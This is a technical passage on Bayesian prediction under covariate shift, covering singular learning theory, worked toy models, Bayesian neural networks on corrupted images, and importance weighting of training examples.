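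*Asymptotically Constant-Risk Predictive Densities* presents the trace as a known leading term and applies it to logistic regression under covariate shift. In logistic regression the trace depends on the true parameter, so the same shift can raise or lower the test error. Suppose the log-odds of a positive output at input x are wx, training inputs are 1 or 2 with equal probability, and test inputs are always 2. If the true w is 0, the trace is 1.6 and the test error is 0.8/n. If the true w is 3, the output at x = 2 is almost certain to be positive, the trace is only 0.36 and the test error is 0.18/n. The paper also constructs priors that put more weight on the worst-case parameter as n grows. These priors lower the largest error over all true parameters, but only by order n^(−3/2).

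The effect is smaller still for priors that are smooth and do not change with n. Komaki (2015) proves in *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities* that two such priors give errors that differ only at order 1/n². He also finds a natural default prior for the shifted case, proportional to det(I0)/√det(I1). Without a shift, it reduces to √det(I0), which is the Jeffreys prior, a standard default.

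The trace also limits what other methods can achieve. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in realizable models and beyond a certain sample size, the test error of maximum likelihood is with high probability at most a constant times Tr(I1 I0⁻¹) log d / n. It also proves that, for every estimator, the worst-case ratio of average test error to the trace over a neighbourhood of true parameters is at least 1/(50n). So no method can improve on the trace by more than a constant factor in this worst-case sense, although the constants in the two bounds are far apart. The conditions include an invertible Fisher matrix, which excludes the two-weight network in its own coordinates.

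### An infinite M with a modest error

The results of Ge and colleagues do not require a finite M. The line y = wx + noise shows how far M and the error can diverge. With training inputs normal with variance 1 and test inputs normal with variance 4, the density ratio is

q1(x)/q0(x) = ½ exp(3x²/8),

which grows without limit. Even its average over the test inputs is infinite. But I0 = E0[x²] = 1 and I1 = E1[x²] = 4, so the test error is 4/(2n) = 2/n, just four times the error without a shift. With a flat prior and n = 100, averaging the exact divergence ½ log(1 + x²/A) gives 0.0193 on test inputs and 0.0050 on training inputs, a ratio of 3.8.

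The error stays modest because the model is a straight line through the origin. Inputs near zero carry information about the same slope that governs the predictions far away, and the error grows only as x², while large inputs are still rare under q1. A model with a separate parameter for rare inputs behaves differently. Add a step to get

y = wx + c·1{x > 3} + noise,

where 1{x > 3} equals 1 for inputs above 3 and 0 otherwise. Training inputs exceed 3 about once in 740 draws, and test inputs about once in 15. The trace is now about 52.6, so the test error is about 26/n, compared with 1/n on the training distribution. The formula also takes longer to become accurate, since a sample of 10,000 contains only about 13 inputs that say anything about c.

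M depends only on the two input distributions, but the test error also depends on how learning at one input affects the model's predictions at others. In a realizable problem, a finite M guarantees that the test error shrinks whenever G0 does, but this can also happen when M is infinite. If M is infinite because some test inputs never occur in training, whether the test error shrinks with G0 depends on whether the model links those inputs to ones that do occur.

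### Singular models: an average along the optimal set

The trace formula needs an invertible I0, so it does not apply directly to singular models. A heuristic calculation, which does not come from the papers above, suggests a substitute. The calculation uses a posterior without sampling noise, proportional to φ(w) exp(−nK0(w)), in place of the real one.

Let h(w) = K1(w)/K0(w) for every w outside the optimal set. If M is finite, h(w) never exceeds M. For large n, the volume law implies that nK0(w) has a density proportional to u^(λ−1) e^(−u) under the noise-free posterior, with mean λ. If m is above 1, this holds to leading order, with corrections of order 1/log n. The posterior average of K0 is therefore about λ/n, and the average of K1 is the average of K0(w)h(w).

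Next, consider all the parameters at which K0 equals some small t, and average h over them, weighting each by the prior volume around it. Call the limit of this average h̄ as t shrinks to zero. Since the posterior concentrates on parameters where K0 is of order 1/n, the average of K1 is about h̄ times the average of K0. This gives

G1(n) ≈ λh̄/n.

The learning coefficient still appears, multiplied by h̄, an average of the loss ratio near the optimal set. If the density ratio lies between ε and M, so does h̄, which agrees with the bounds above.

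In a regular model, h depends only on the direction from w0, and its average over all directions is Tr(I0⁻¹I1)/d. Multiplying this average by λ = d/2 gives the trace formula again. In the two-weight network, K1 is a constant multiple of K0, so h̄ = E1[x²]/E0[x²] wherever the posterior concentrates. The earlier formula for the network's test error therefore holds even when the true slope is zero and the optimal weights form a cross.

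A single hidden unit with a bias is a less trivial case. Let the model be

y = a·max(0, x − b) + noise,

with a uniform prior on a between −1 and 1 and on b between −1/2 and 1/2. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true output is pure noise. The optimal set is the line a = 0, because b has no effect once a is zero. The training loss is

K0 = a²(1 − b)³/12,

so λ = 1/2, whereas d/2 = 1. If the test inputs are uniform on the inner half of the interval, then

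K1 = a²(1/2 − b)³/6 and h = 2 [ (1/2 − b)/(1 − b) ]³.

This ratio falls from 0.59 at b = −1/2 to zero at b = 1/2, where the unit is inactive on every test input. The volume of near-optimal parameters around each b is proportional to (1 − b)^(−3/2). Averaging h with this volume as the weight gives h̄ = 0.17, so the test error is about 0.09/n, compared with 0.5/n on the training distribution.

The prior has more influence here than in a regular model. A prior that puts nearly all its weight near b = −1/2 gives a test error of about 0.30/n, and one that favours b near 1/2 gives an error close to zero. The error on the training distribution is 1/(2n) in every case. So changing the prior can change the leading term of G1 without affecting λ or the leading term of G0. In regular models, by Komaki's result, a comparable change appears only at order 1/n².

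### What the noise-free calculation leaves out

In a singular model, noise in the data affects how the posterior is spread over the optimal set. For the hidden unit, integrating out a from the real posterior multiplies the weight of each b by exp(ξ(b)²/2), where ξ(b) is approximately a standard normal variable that measures how well a unit with bias b fits the noise in the sample. This effect does not shrink as n grows, so the 0.09/n above is only an approximation even for very large samples.

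A second gap arises because the calculation averages K1 over individual parameters, while the Bayesian prediction averages the parameters' predictions first. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) distinguishes the Bayes error of the averaged prediction from the Gibbs error of one parameter drawn at random from the posterior. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes the singular fluctuation, which accounts for the difference between these errors on the training distribution.

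In a regular model without a shift, the Gibbs error is d/n, twice the Bayes error. Half comes from the distance between ŵ and w0, and half from the spread of the posterior around ŵ. The noise-free posterior has only the spread, but it gives the right Bayes error because ŵ − w0 and the posterior have the same covariance, I0⁻¹/n. This match holds for any test distribution. In a singular model, the λ/n law guarantees the match on q0, but I know of no such guarantee on q1. The bound Mλ/n does not depend on this match.

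### Experiments on singular models

In *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (2007), Yamazaki and Watanabe tested the 2007 theory in experiments on singular models, which they call non-regular. They report that the results support the theory, including the factors it identifies as changing the error. They also observe that the basis function, the fixed function a model applies to its weighted input, is important in some cases.

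The loss ratio h may explain the role of the basis function. When the true output is pure noise and the test inputs shift to the outer half of the training interval, the linear network y = abx + noise has h = 1.75 everywhere. For the network y = a·tanh(bx) + noise, h is also 1.75 near b = 0, but it falls towards 1 as |b| grows, because |tanh(bx)| becomes nearly constant except at small inputs. For very large samples, the tanh network's posterior concentrates near a = b = 0, where the two models behave alike. But the share of the posterior away from that point shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so at realistic sample sizes the shift should raise the tanh network's test error less. Both networks have learning coefficient λ = 1/2 and multiplicity m = 2, so the difference would not show up in either quantity.

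## What happens when the test data contain inputs that training never showed?

If some test inputs never occur in training, M is infinite and the bound M·G0 does not limit the test error. Other error bounds have the same limitation. For example, *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) assumes a finite density ratio and notes that this requires every test input to lie within the range of the training inputs. Singular learning theory still predicts which parameters the posterior favours, and we can then calculate the predictions those parameters give on the new inputs. In general the test error tends to a constant above zero that λ does not determine.

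### Where the posterior settles on the optimal set

In a realizable problem, all optimal parameters give the same predictions on the training inputs, so the likelihood cannot separate them. The posterior separates them by the volume of nearly optimal parameters around each one. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) restates Watanabe's free energy expansion for a small ball around one optimal parameter, with the local learning coefficient and its multiplicity in place of λ and m. If two such balls have coefficients 1/4 and 1/2, both with multiplicity 1, the posterior odds in favour of the first grow like n^(1/4). The posterior therefore concentrates where the local coefficient is smallest, regardless of what the parameters there predict on inputs outside the training distribution.

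The resolved coordinates from Hironaka's theorem also show how the posterior spreads over the part of the optimal set that it favours. Suppose that K0 has the form u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) with volume factors |uⱼ|^(hⱼ), and that only the first coordinate attains the minimum that defines λ. Then the posterior settles on the surface u₁ = 0, with a density proportional to

prior × |u₂|^(h₂ − 2λk₂) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d − 2λk_d).

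For all the other coordinates, (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) is above λ, so every exponent is above −1 and the density has a finite integral. Sampling noise multiplies the density by another factor. In the formula that Nagayasu and Watanabe use for the marginal likelihood, this factor is the integral of t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(u)) over positive t, where ξ(u) is a random function that depends on the training sample. The density on the surface therefore depends on the prior, the shape of K0 and the training noise, but not on q1.

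### A model with two parameters, worked through

Consider the model

y = ab²x₁ + ax₂ + noise,

with unit normal noise and independent standard normal priors on a and b. The true function is zero, so the output is pure noise. At test time x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables, but during training x₂ is always 0. The two losses are

K0 = a²b⁴/2 and K1 = (a²b⁴ + a²)/2.

K0 has the same form as the earlier a²b⁴ example, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The optimal set consists of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. On the line a = 0, the model correctly predicts zero for every input. On the line b = 0, it predicts ax₂, which is correct in training but wrong on the new inputs unless a is also zero. Away from the point where the lines cross, the local coefficient is 1/2 on a = 0 and 1/4 on b = 0. The posterior therefore moves towards the line b = 0, where the predictions on the new inputs are wrong.

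The following calculation uses the noise-free posterior, proportional to the prior times exp(−nK0). For a fixed a, the factor exp(−na²b⁴/2) is close to 1 only where |b| is below about (na²)^(−1/4). Integrating over b therefore multiplies the weight of a by something proportional to |a|^(−1/2). In the limit, the density of a is proportional to

|a|^(−1/2) exp(−a²/2),

as the general formula says. Under this density, a²/2 follows a gamma distribution with shape 1/4, whose mean is 1/4. The posterior average of K0 falls as 0.25/n, but the posterior average of K1 tends to 0.25 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural).

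The limit is slow to arrive. Let B be the posterior mean of b². Integrating by parts gives an exact formula for any n:

average of K1 = (1 + B)/4 + (1 − B)/(4n).

B is about 0.68·n^(−1/4) for large n, so the average test loss is 0.28 at n = 1,000 and still 0.26 at n = 100,000, while the training loss falls from 0.00022 to 0.0000024. The training data force a close to zero where |b| is above 1/2, and the share of the posterior in that region drops from 20% at n = 100 to 3% at n = 100,000. So more data move the posterior away from the parameters that would be right at test time.

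In the earlier model with the term c·max(0, x − 1), the training data contained no information about c, so its posterior equaled its prior. Here the training data do change the prediction for x₂, because the same weight a also multiplies b²x₁. The mean of a² falls from 1 under the prior to 1/2 in the limiting posterior. The data contain no evidence about x₂, but the mean falls because a wider range of b fits the training data when |a| is smaller.

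Averaging the predictions over the posterior before scoring them lowers the limiting test error from 0.25 nats, for a single parameter drawn from the posterior, to about 0.036 nats, computed by numerical integration. In the noise-free posterior, a is as likely to be positive as negative, so the averaged prediction at any x₂ has the correct mean, zero, but its spread is too wide. The test error therefore stays positive, while the error on the training distribution goes to zero.

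Training noise does not change the limit of 0.25, because it does not affect the distribution of |a|, but it does make one sign of a more probable than the other. If x₁ and the output happen to have a sample correlation one standard deviation above zero, the posterior probability that a is positive is about 74%, and the Bayesian prediction shifts upwards for positive x₂. Divergence is convex in the prediction, so unequal sign probabilities raise the average test error above 0.036.

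### Why λ does not determine the constant

A small change to the model gives the same λ and a different limit. Let the second term be bx₂ instead of ax₂:

y = ab²x₁ + bx₂ + noise.

With x₂ = 0 in training, K0 is unchanged, and so are the posterior, the free energy, λ and WAIC on every training sample. But K1 is now (a²b⁴ + b²)/2, and the posterior concentrates at b = 0, where the predictions are right for all inputs. The average test loss tends to zero, though much more slowly than 1/n. It is about 0.34·n^(−1/4), which is 0.06 at n = 1,000 and 0.02 at n = 100,000. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data.

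The constant also depends on the prior. In the original model, if the prior variance of a is σ², the average test loss tends to σ²/4. A variance of 4 gives 1 nat and a variance of 0.01 gives 0.0025 nats, although λ = 1/4 in both cases. Reducing the variance is safe here only because the true function is zero. If the model needed a large a to fit the effect of x₁, a small prior variance would make that effect harder to learn.

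### A few examples of the new input delay the usual law

Now let x₂ be present, with its standard normal distribution, in a fraction ε of the training inputs. The training loss becomes

K0 = a²(b⁴ + ε)/2.

The factor b⁴ + ε is positive everywhere, so the optimal set is only the line a = 0, and λ rises from 1/4 to 1/2 however small ε is. The density ratio has a finite maximum, M = 1/ε, so the test error must shrink to zero.

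At moderate n, however, the posterior hardly differs from the one with no x₂ at all. Replacing a by a/√(1 + nε) turns the new posterior into the old one with a smaller sample size, n/(1 + nε). The average of a²/2 is then the old value divided by 1 + nε, so the average test loss is roughly

1 / (4(1 + nε)).

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 0.125 at n = 1,000 and 0.0025 at n = 100,000. Exact integration gives slightly higher values, 0.143 and 0.0028, because the formula leaves out the spread of b. The table shows the exact noise-free averages and the large-sample law for this case, 280/n.

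| n | Expected training examples with x₂ | Average test loss, ε = 0 | Average test loss, ε = 0.001 | Large-sample law, 280/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.278 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.267 | 0.0255 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.259 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |

The law overstates the loss by a factor of ten at n = 100 and by a factor of two at n = 1,000. It becomes accurate only when n is many times 1/ε, so that the sample contains many examples with x₂. If a kind of input makes up one part in a billion of the training distribution, a training set of a million examples behaves like one that lacks it, even though the theorems for finite M apply.

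The same delay affects estimates of λ. The sampling estimator of Lau and colleagues has an effective sample size of nβ, or n/log n, which is only about 145 at n = 1,000. Without sampling noise, and with sampling over the whole parameter space, the estimate for ε = 0.001 is about 0.24. This is close to the λ of the model without x₂ and less than half the true value.

Chen and Murfet prove a related result for models of token sequences, such as transformers. They decompose the data distribution into patterns, which they call modes, and order them by size. Under assumptions about how weakly the model's gradients respond to small modes, estimates of the local learning coefficient are insensitive to modes below a threshold set by β, so they describe an "effective" distribution that lacks those modes. This argument rests on the model's gradients, whereas the delay above comes from sample size alone,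 but in both cases an estimated coefficient may reflect only the common patterns in the training data. A pattern too rare to affect the estimate may be common at test time.

### Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found a similar failure in image classifiers. It compared Bayesian neural networks with ordinarily trained ones on images that differ from the training images. Most earlier work had used approximations to the posterior that need little compute. This paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs a lot of compute but is close to exact.

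They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They kept 90 posterior samples from a single chain, and on the fully connected MNIST network they checked that accuracy changed little with up to 1,200 samples. They compared the results with a MAP solution, the single weight vector with the highest posterior density, which corresponds to ordinary training with weight decay, and with an ensemble of ten such solutions. The test images included some with added noise, blur, fog or changed brightness, and some from other datasets.

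For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP solution on clean test images. On the most heavily pixelated images, it reached 44%, against 69% for MAP. Smaller networks behaved similarly. A fully connected network on MNIST classified clean digits with 98.2% accuracy using the Bayesian average and 98.5% using MAP. Adding Gaussian noise to the images reduced these to 43.2% and 70.6%. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST classified photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 points less accurate than MAP.

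The Bayesian networks were still competitive when the corruption shifted, rotated or rescaled the digit. On a second set of natural photographs, they beat a single MAP solution but not the ensemble.

### Why averaging did worse than a single set of weights

Izmailov and colleagues begin their explanation with pixels that are black in every MNIST training image, such as those in the corners. During training, the weights attached to such a pixel always multiply zero, so they do not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the rest, their posterior equals their prior, and each posterior sample contains random weights for these pixels. Noise in a test image makes the pixels non-zero, and the random weights pass the noise on to the rest of the network. The MAP solution sets the same weights to zero, where the prior density is highest, so these pixels do not affect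 its output.

The result extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. If all training inputs satisfy c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d = c₀ for some constants, and the first layer's weights and biases have an independent normal prior, then the matching combination of weights and bias keeps its prior distribution for every hidden unit. MAP sets that combination to zero. A test input that violates the equation therefore changes the Bayesian prediction but not the MAP prediction.

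For a convolutional network, the relevant property is a dependence among the pixels of small patches. This fits the results, since moving a digit barely changes the statistics of its patches, whereas noise breaks the dependence.

To test this, Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training data, which are directions ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. Along directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights closely matched the prior and the MAP weights were near zero. Noise added along the 50 directions with the least variation harmed the Bayesian average but barely affected MAP. Both were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

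In singular learning theory, these weight combinations are flat directions of K0 along which K1 varies. In the two-parameter model, the weight a does affect the training predictions, so the lemma about unused weights does not apply and the posterior of a differs from its prior. The MAP comparison still holds. The posterior density is highest at a = b = 0, where the model predicts zero for all inputs, so MAP has no test loss.

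MAP does well in both cases because it ignores the new input, which is irrelevant to the correct output. In the corrupted images, noise in the corner of a picture carries no information about the digit. If the rule in the two-parameter model were instead y = x₂ + noise, the training data would look the same, since x₂ is 0 in training. MAP would still predict zero, and its test loss would be 0.5 nats for every n.

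This problem mostly does not arise in models that are linear in their parameters. In Bayesian linear regression with a normal prior, the mean of the Bayesian prediction equals the MAP prediction, so both have the same accuracy, and only the Bayesian uncertainty grows along directions without training data. The model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂ is not linear in its parameters, so training noise in x₁ can shift its mean prediction for x₂.

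Very small training sets produce the same effect, because many input directions are constant within a small sample even if they vary in the population. With 50 MNIST examples, the Bayesian network reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits and MAP reached 66.4%. With 1,000 examples, they were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%. This change resembles the step from nε below 1 to nε well above 1 in the two-parameter model, although the experiment does not isolate that cause.

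The argument also explains why approximations that take less computation and match the posterior less accurately were more robust. An ensemble averages several MAP-like solutions, each of which has small weights along the unused directions. Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, so it usually cannot reproduce the prior along a combination of many weights. It reached 62.5% on the noisy digits, compared with 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for MAP.

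### Changing the prior

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a remedy called EmpCov, which replaces the prior on the first layer's weights with a normal prior whose covariance is αΣ plus a small constant times the identity matrix. Here Σ is the covariance of the training inputs and α sets the scale. In directions where the training inputs do not vary, the prior variance is tiny, so the posterior samples have weights close to zero, as the MAP solution does.

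For a convolutional network on MNIST with Gaussian noise, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did not help with fog or brightness, which shift all pixels in the same direction. For those, Izmailov and colleagues built another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero. With the other standard priors they tried, including heavy-tailed ones, the Bayesian average remained less accurate than MAP. On images with reduced contrast, it was less accurate than MAP even with EmpCov.

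EmpCov did not help with a different kind of shift either. In one experiment, ten added pixels in each training digit revealed its class, and the test digits lacked them. The added pixels vary strongly in training, so the prior allows large weights on them. EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and left the convolutional network's unchanged at about 64%. The training data support two rules, one based on the added pixels and one on the digit's shape. This is a small instance of the competing objectives discussed later.

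### Later work

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that EmpCov only made Bayesian networks perform as well as ensembles and acts only on the input layer. Their method, ShiftMatch, leaves the prior and the training procedure unchanged. At test time, it transforms each layer's activity on a batch of test images so that its mean and spatial covariance match those of the training data. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they report improvements of 24.6% for Bayesian networks and 12.4% for ensembles, with the Bayesian networks overtaking the ensembles.

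Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of inputs from the test distribution, so the two methods are not compared on equal terms. In the model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂, ShiftMatch would set x₂ to zero because x₂ has no variance in training. The test loss would then equal the training loss, about 0.25/n. If the rule were y = x₂ + noise, however, ShiftMatch would remove the only useful input.

Another approach, used in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022), is to give each weight a single MAP estimate and infer a posterior only over a much smaller set of random variables attached to the network's nodes. Weights along unused directions then do not take random values from the prior. But as with MAP, predictions along those directions depend on a default rather than on evidence.

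Random weights along unused directions can help detect unfamiliar inputs, because they make the posterior samples disagree on them. In the two-parameter model, the Bayesian prediction has a limiting variance of 1 + x₂²/2 when x₂ is present and 1 when it is absent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian and four deterministic scores for flagging unfamiliar images, with networks trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The Bayesian scores did better than the corresponding deterministic ones. Detecting an unfamiliar image is a different task from classifying it correctly, the task at which the Bayesian networks of 2021 failed. Izmailov and colleagues had already argued that good uncertainty estimates should not amount to "I have little idea" about an image that is slightly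 corrupted but still easy to recognize.

More recent work suggests that the prior matters for more than unused inputs. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) studies networks with more weights than the task needs, using far more posterior samples than earlier studies. It finds that redundancy produces weight posteriors that are structured and aligned with the prior, with weight shifting along sets of parameters that have equal probability. Movement along such sets may be harmless on the training distribution. But parameters that agree there can give different predictions on inputs that never occurred in training, and the prior then affects how much weight each prediction gets.

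## Does reweighting the training examples repair the damage?

Reweighting is an older response to a shift than changing the prior. It keeps the prior and changes how much each training example counts. Hidetoshi Shimodaira developed it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) for cases such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the population of interest. An input that is common at test time but rare in training gets a large weight. Reweighting can remove the error that remains when the model cannot represent the true rule. In a realizable model it usually just adds noise, and it cannot supply inputs missing from the training data.

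### The weighted objective

Write ρ(x) = q1(x)/q0(x) for the density ratio and ℓ(x,w) for the average log loss of parameter w at input x. Then

∫ q0(x) ρ(x) ℓ(x,w) dx = ∫ q1(x) ℓ(x,w) dx,

because q0 cancels. So if w is fixed, the weighted training loss

−(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)

has the test loss as its expected value, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give this derivation and call the method theoretically valid but unstable in practice. The cancellation works only if q0 is positive wherever q1 is.

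A few examples with very large weights can dominate the sum and make the estimate change a lot from one sample to the next. Shimodaira's remedy is to use the weight ρ(x)^τ, with τ between 0 and 1. (Several papers write λ for this exponent, but here λ is the learning coefficient.) With τ = 0 every example counts equally, and τ = 1 gives the full correction. In *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023), an intermediate τ amounts to training on inputs from a density proportional to q0^(1−τ) q1^τ. The best parameter for that density is usually not the best one for q1, which introduces a bias, but the weights are more even, so the estimate varies less.

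The weighted posterior applies the same weights in Bayesian learning:

p_τ(w|Dₙ) ∝ φ(w) Πᵢ p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w)^(ρ(xᵢ)^τ).

Shimodaira's paper also covers a weighted Bayesian prediction. The weighted posterior raises each example's likelihood to a power. It does not follow from Bayes' rule, because a probability density raised to a power other than 1 generally does not integrate to 1.

### When the model cannot represent the rule

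The earlier cubic example fits a straight line to y = x³ + noise, with test inputs from the inner half of the training interval. The density ratio is 2 on the inner half and 0 elsewhere, so any positive τ discards the outer half of the data. The fitted slope then tends to 0.15 instead of 0.6, and the excess test error of 0.0084 disappears. But the slope now depends on half as many examples, all with small inputs, so its random error contributes 1/n to the test error instead of about 1/(8n). With fewer than about 100 examples, the unweighted fit is better.

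The following example shows the effect of τ when the weights vary smoothly. Suppose that training inputs are normal with variance 1, test inputs are normal with variance 1/4, and the true rule is y = x + 0.1x³ + noise. The best slope is 1.3 for the training distribution and 1.075 for the test distribution. With τ = 1/2, the estimate tends to 1.12. The table shows how much the test error exceeds that of the best slope for the test distribution, calculated from the leading terms for large n.

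| n | τ = 0 | τ = 1/2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0078 | 0.0027 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 0.00050 | 0.00043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0063 | 0.00028 | 0.00004 |

The full correction is better with enough data, but at n = 100 the half-strength weights do better. Shimodaira likewise found that the best weights for moderate samples lie between no correction and full correction, and proposed choosing them with an information criterion.

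Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems the weighted estimate converges to the best parameter for the test distribution, while ordinary maximum likelihood does not. They also bound the weighted estimate's excess error by a multiple of 1/n, but the bound requires a finite M.

Flexible models can be misspecified too, for instance when the model contains only smooth functions and the true one has a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, whose function class can be anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the sample grows, the fit tends to the function in the class closest to the truth, and the weights determine how that distance is measured. If the class contains the true function, every choice of weights leads to the same limit.

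### When the model can represent the rule

In a realizable problem, the true rule has the lowest loss at every input, so reweighting the inputs cannot give another rule a lower loss. If the density ratio is positive on all training inputs, the optimal set does not change. If the ratio is zero on some of them, weighting discards the information they carry. In the earlier model with the term c·max(0, x − 1), training inputs up to 2 determine c. With test inputs between −1 and 1, full weighting discards all the examples that carry information about c, which are those with x > 1.

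In a regular realizable model, full weighting changes the leading test error from Tr(I0⁻¹I1)/(2n) to

Tr(I1⁻¹J)/(2n),

where J averages the Fisher information at each test input multiplied by ρ(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as Ge and colleagues note, this is never smaller than the unweighted error. For the one-slope model y = wx + noise it is 1/n both when the test inputs come from the outer half of the training interval and when they come from the inner half. The unweighted errors are 7/(8n) and 1/(8n).

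Practitioners often summarize the loss by an effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ ρ(xᵢ)²,

which is about n divided by the training average of ρ². It is n/2 for the inner half and for the outer half, although weighting barely matters in one case and multiplies the error by eight in the other.

In high dimensions, reweighting can discard nearly all the training data. In the earlier regression with 20 inputs, each shifted to the outer half of its range, the ratio is 2²⁰ on about one training example in a million and zero on the rest. With a million examples, the weighted fit must estimate 20 coefficients from about one example. The unweighted fit uses the full million and has a test error of only 17.5/n.

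The effective sample size can stay small as n grows. For the line y = wx + noise with training variance 1 and test variance 4, the training average of ρ² is infinite, where ρ is the ratio of test to training density. The unweighted test error is 2/n. Weighting each example by ρ^τ raises the error to about 3.9/n at τ = 1/2, and from τ = 2/3 up, including full weighting at τ = 1, the error falls more slowly than 1/n.

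Weighting also corrects for shifts in inputs that don't affect the output. Suppose the one-slope model has an extra input z that has no effect on y, and z is confined to the inner half of its range at test time. Weighting then discards half the sample and doubles the error from 1/(2n) to 1/n, and ten such inputs multiply it by about a thousand. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first learning a low-dimensional representation that keeps what predicts the output, then weighting only by the shift in that representation. If the functions involved have smoothness 2, reducing 100 inputs to 5 features improves the paper's error bound from n^(−2/104) to n^(−2/9), ignoring logarithms. These rates assume that the representation keeps everything relevant to the output, which training data cannot confirm for an input that never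 varied in training. The paper also proves a more general bound, with extra terms for the information that an imperfect representation loses.

### Rare inputs and missing inputs

Let the model be y = a·x₂ + noise, with a flat prior on a. At test time x₂ is always standard normal, but in training it is present in only a fraction ε of the examples and is 0 in the others. The density ratio is 1/ε for examples with x₂ and 0 for those without it. Examples without x₂ say nothing about a in any case. The weighted estimate is

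â = Σᵢ (1/ε) x₂ᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ (1/ε) x₂ᵢ²,

and the factor 1/ε cancels. The estimate is exactly the same with and without weights, and its mean squared error is about 1/(nε) either way.

However, the posteriors have different variances. The ordinary posterior has variance 1/Σᵢ x₂ᵢ², which is about 1/(nε) and matches the actual error. The weighted posterior has variance of about 1/n, which is too small by a factor of 1/ε because the weighting counts each example with x₂ as 1/ε independent examples. With n = 100,000 and ε = 0.001, the actual error in a is typically 0.1, but the weighted posterior has a standard deviation of 0.003. Its 95% credible interval would contain the true a about 5% of the time.

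This overconfidence noticeably raises the test error only when few training examples have nonzero x₂. Suppose that one training example has x₂ = 1 and all the others have x₂ = 0. At a test input with x₂ = 2, the expected error is 0.80 nats for the ordinary prediction and 2.0 nats for the weighted one with ε = 0.001.

In this model the effective sample size n_eff is nε, so multiplying every weight by n_eff/n = ε restores the ordinary posterior. In models with several parameters, a single factor is generally not enough, because the weighted posterior can be too narrow in one direction and about right in another.

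If ε is zero, there are no training examples with x₂ to reweight. Kimura and Hino's 2023 paper defines covariate shift to require that the training distribution cover the test inputs. Applying the ratio literally without that coverage makes things worse. In the earlier two-parameter model y = ab²x₁ + ax₂, every training example gets a weight of zero, so the weighted posterior is just the prior. The same limit applies to the corrupted digits that Izmailov and colleagues tested, because the clean training digits include no examples with a lit corner pixel.

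### Is unweighted maximum likelihood optimal?

Shimodaira showed that if the model is realizable, the unweighted estimate is optimal among weighted likelihood estimates for large samples. Ge and colleagues used the two bounds based on Tr(I1 I0⁻¹) described earlier to extend this result, up to a constant factor, to finite samples and all estimators.

The proofs need an invertible Fisher matrix. The upper bound contains I0⁻¹, and the sample size beyond which it applies depends on the size of I0⁻¹, which grows without limit as I0 approaches a singular matrix. The lower bound explicitly assumes that I0 and I1 are positive definite throughout a neighbourhood. The upper bound also assumes that the training loss has a single local minimum, though Ge and colleagues relax this for one model, y = (x·β)² + noise, where β and −β fit equally well. That model has two separate optimal points, whereas the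 optimal parameters of a singular model typically form a curve or a surface. Ge and colleagues list removing both assumptions as future work.

Some models are singular only because of how they are parameterized. Taking the slope s = ab as the parameter turns the two-weight network into ordinary linear regression, to which the theorem applies. This does not work for the hidden unit y = a·max(0, x − b) + noise when the true output is pure noise, because b has no effect when a = 0 but matters otherwise. Maximum likelihood is also a poor default in singular models.

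Even without singularities, the optimality result covers only models with finitely many parameters. Ge and colleagues cite results by Ma and coauthors on kernel methods. If M is finite, unweighted kernel ridge regression is optimal for a large family of kernels. If M is infinite but ρ has a finite second moment, a version with truncated weights is optimal, and the unweighted fit can be provably worse.

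### Weighting in large networks

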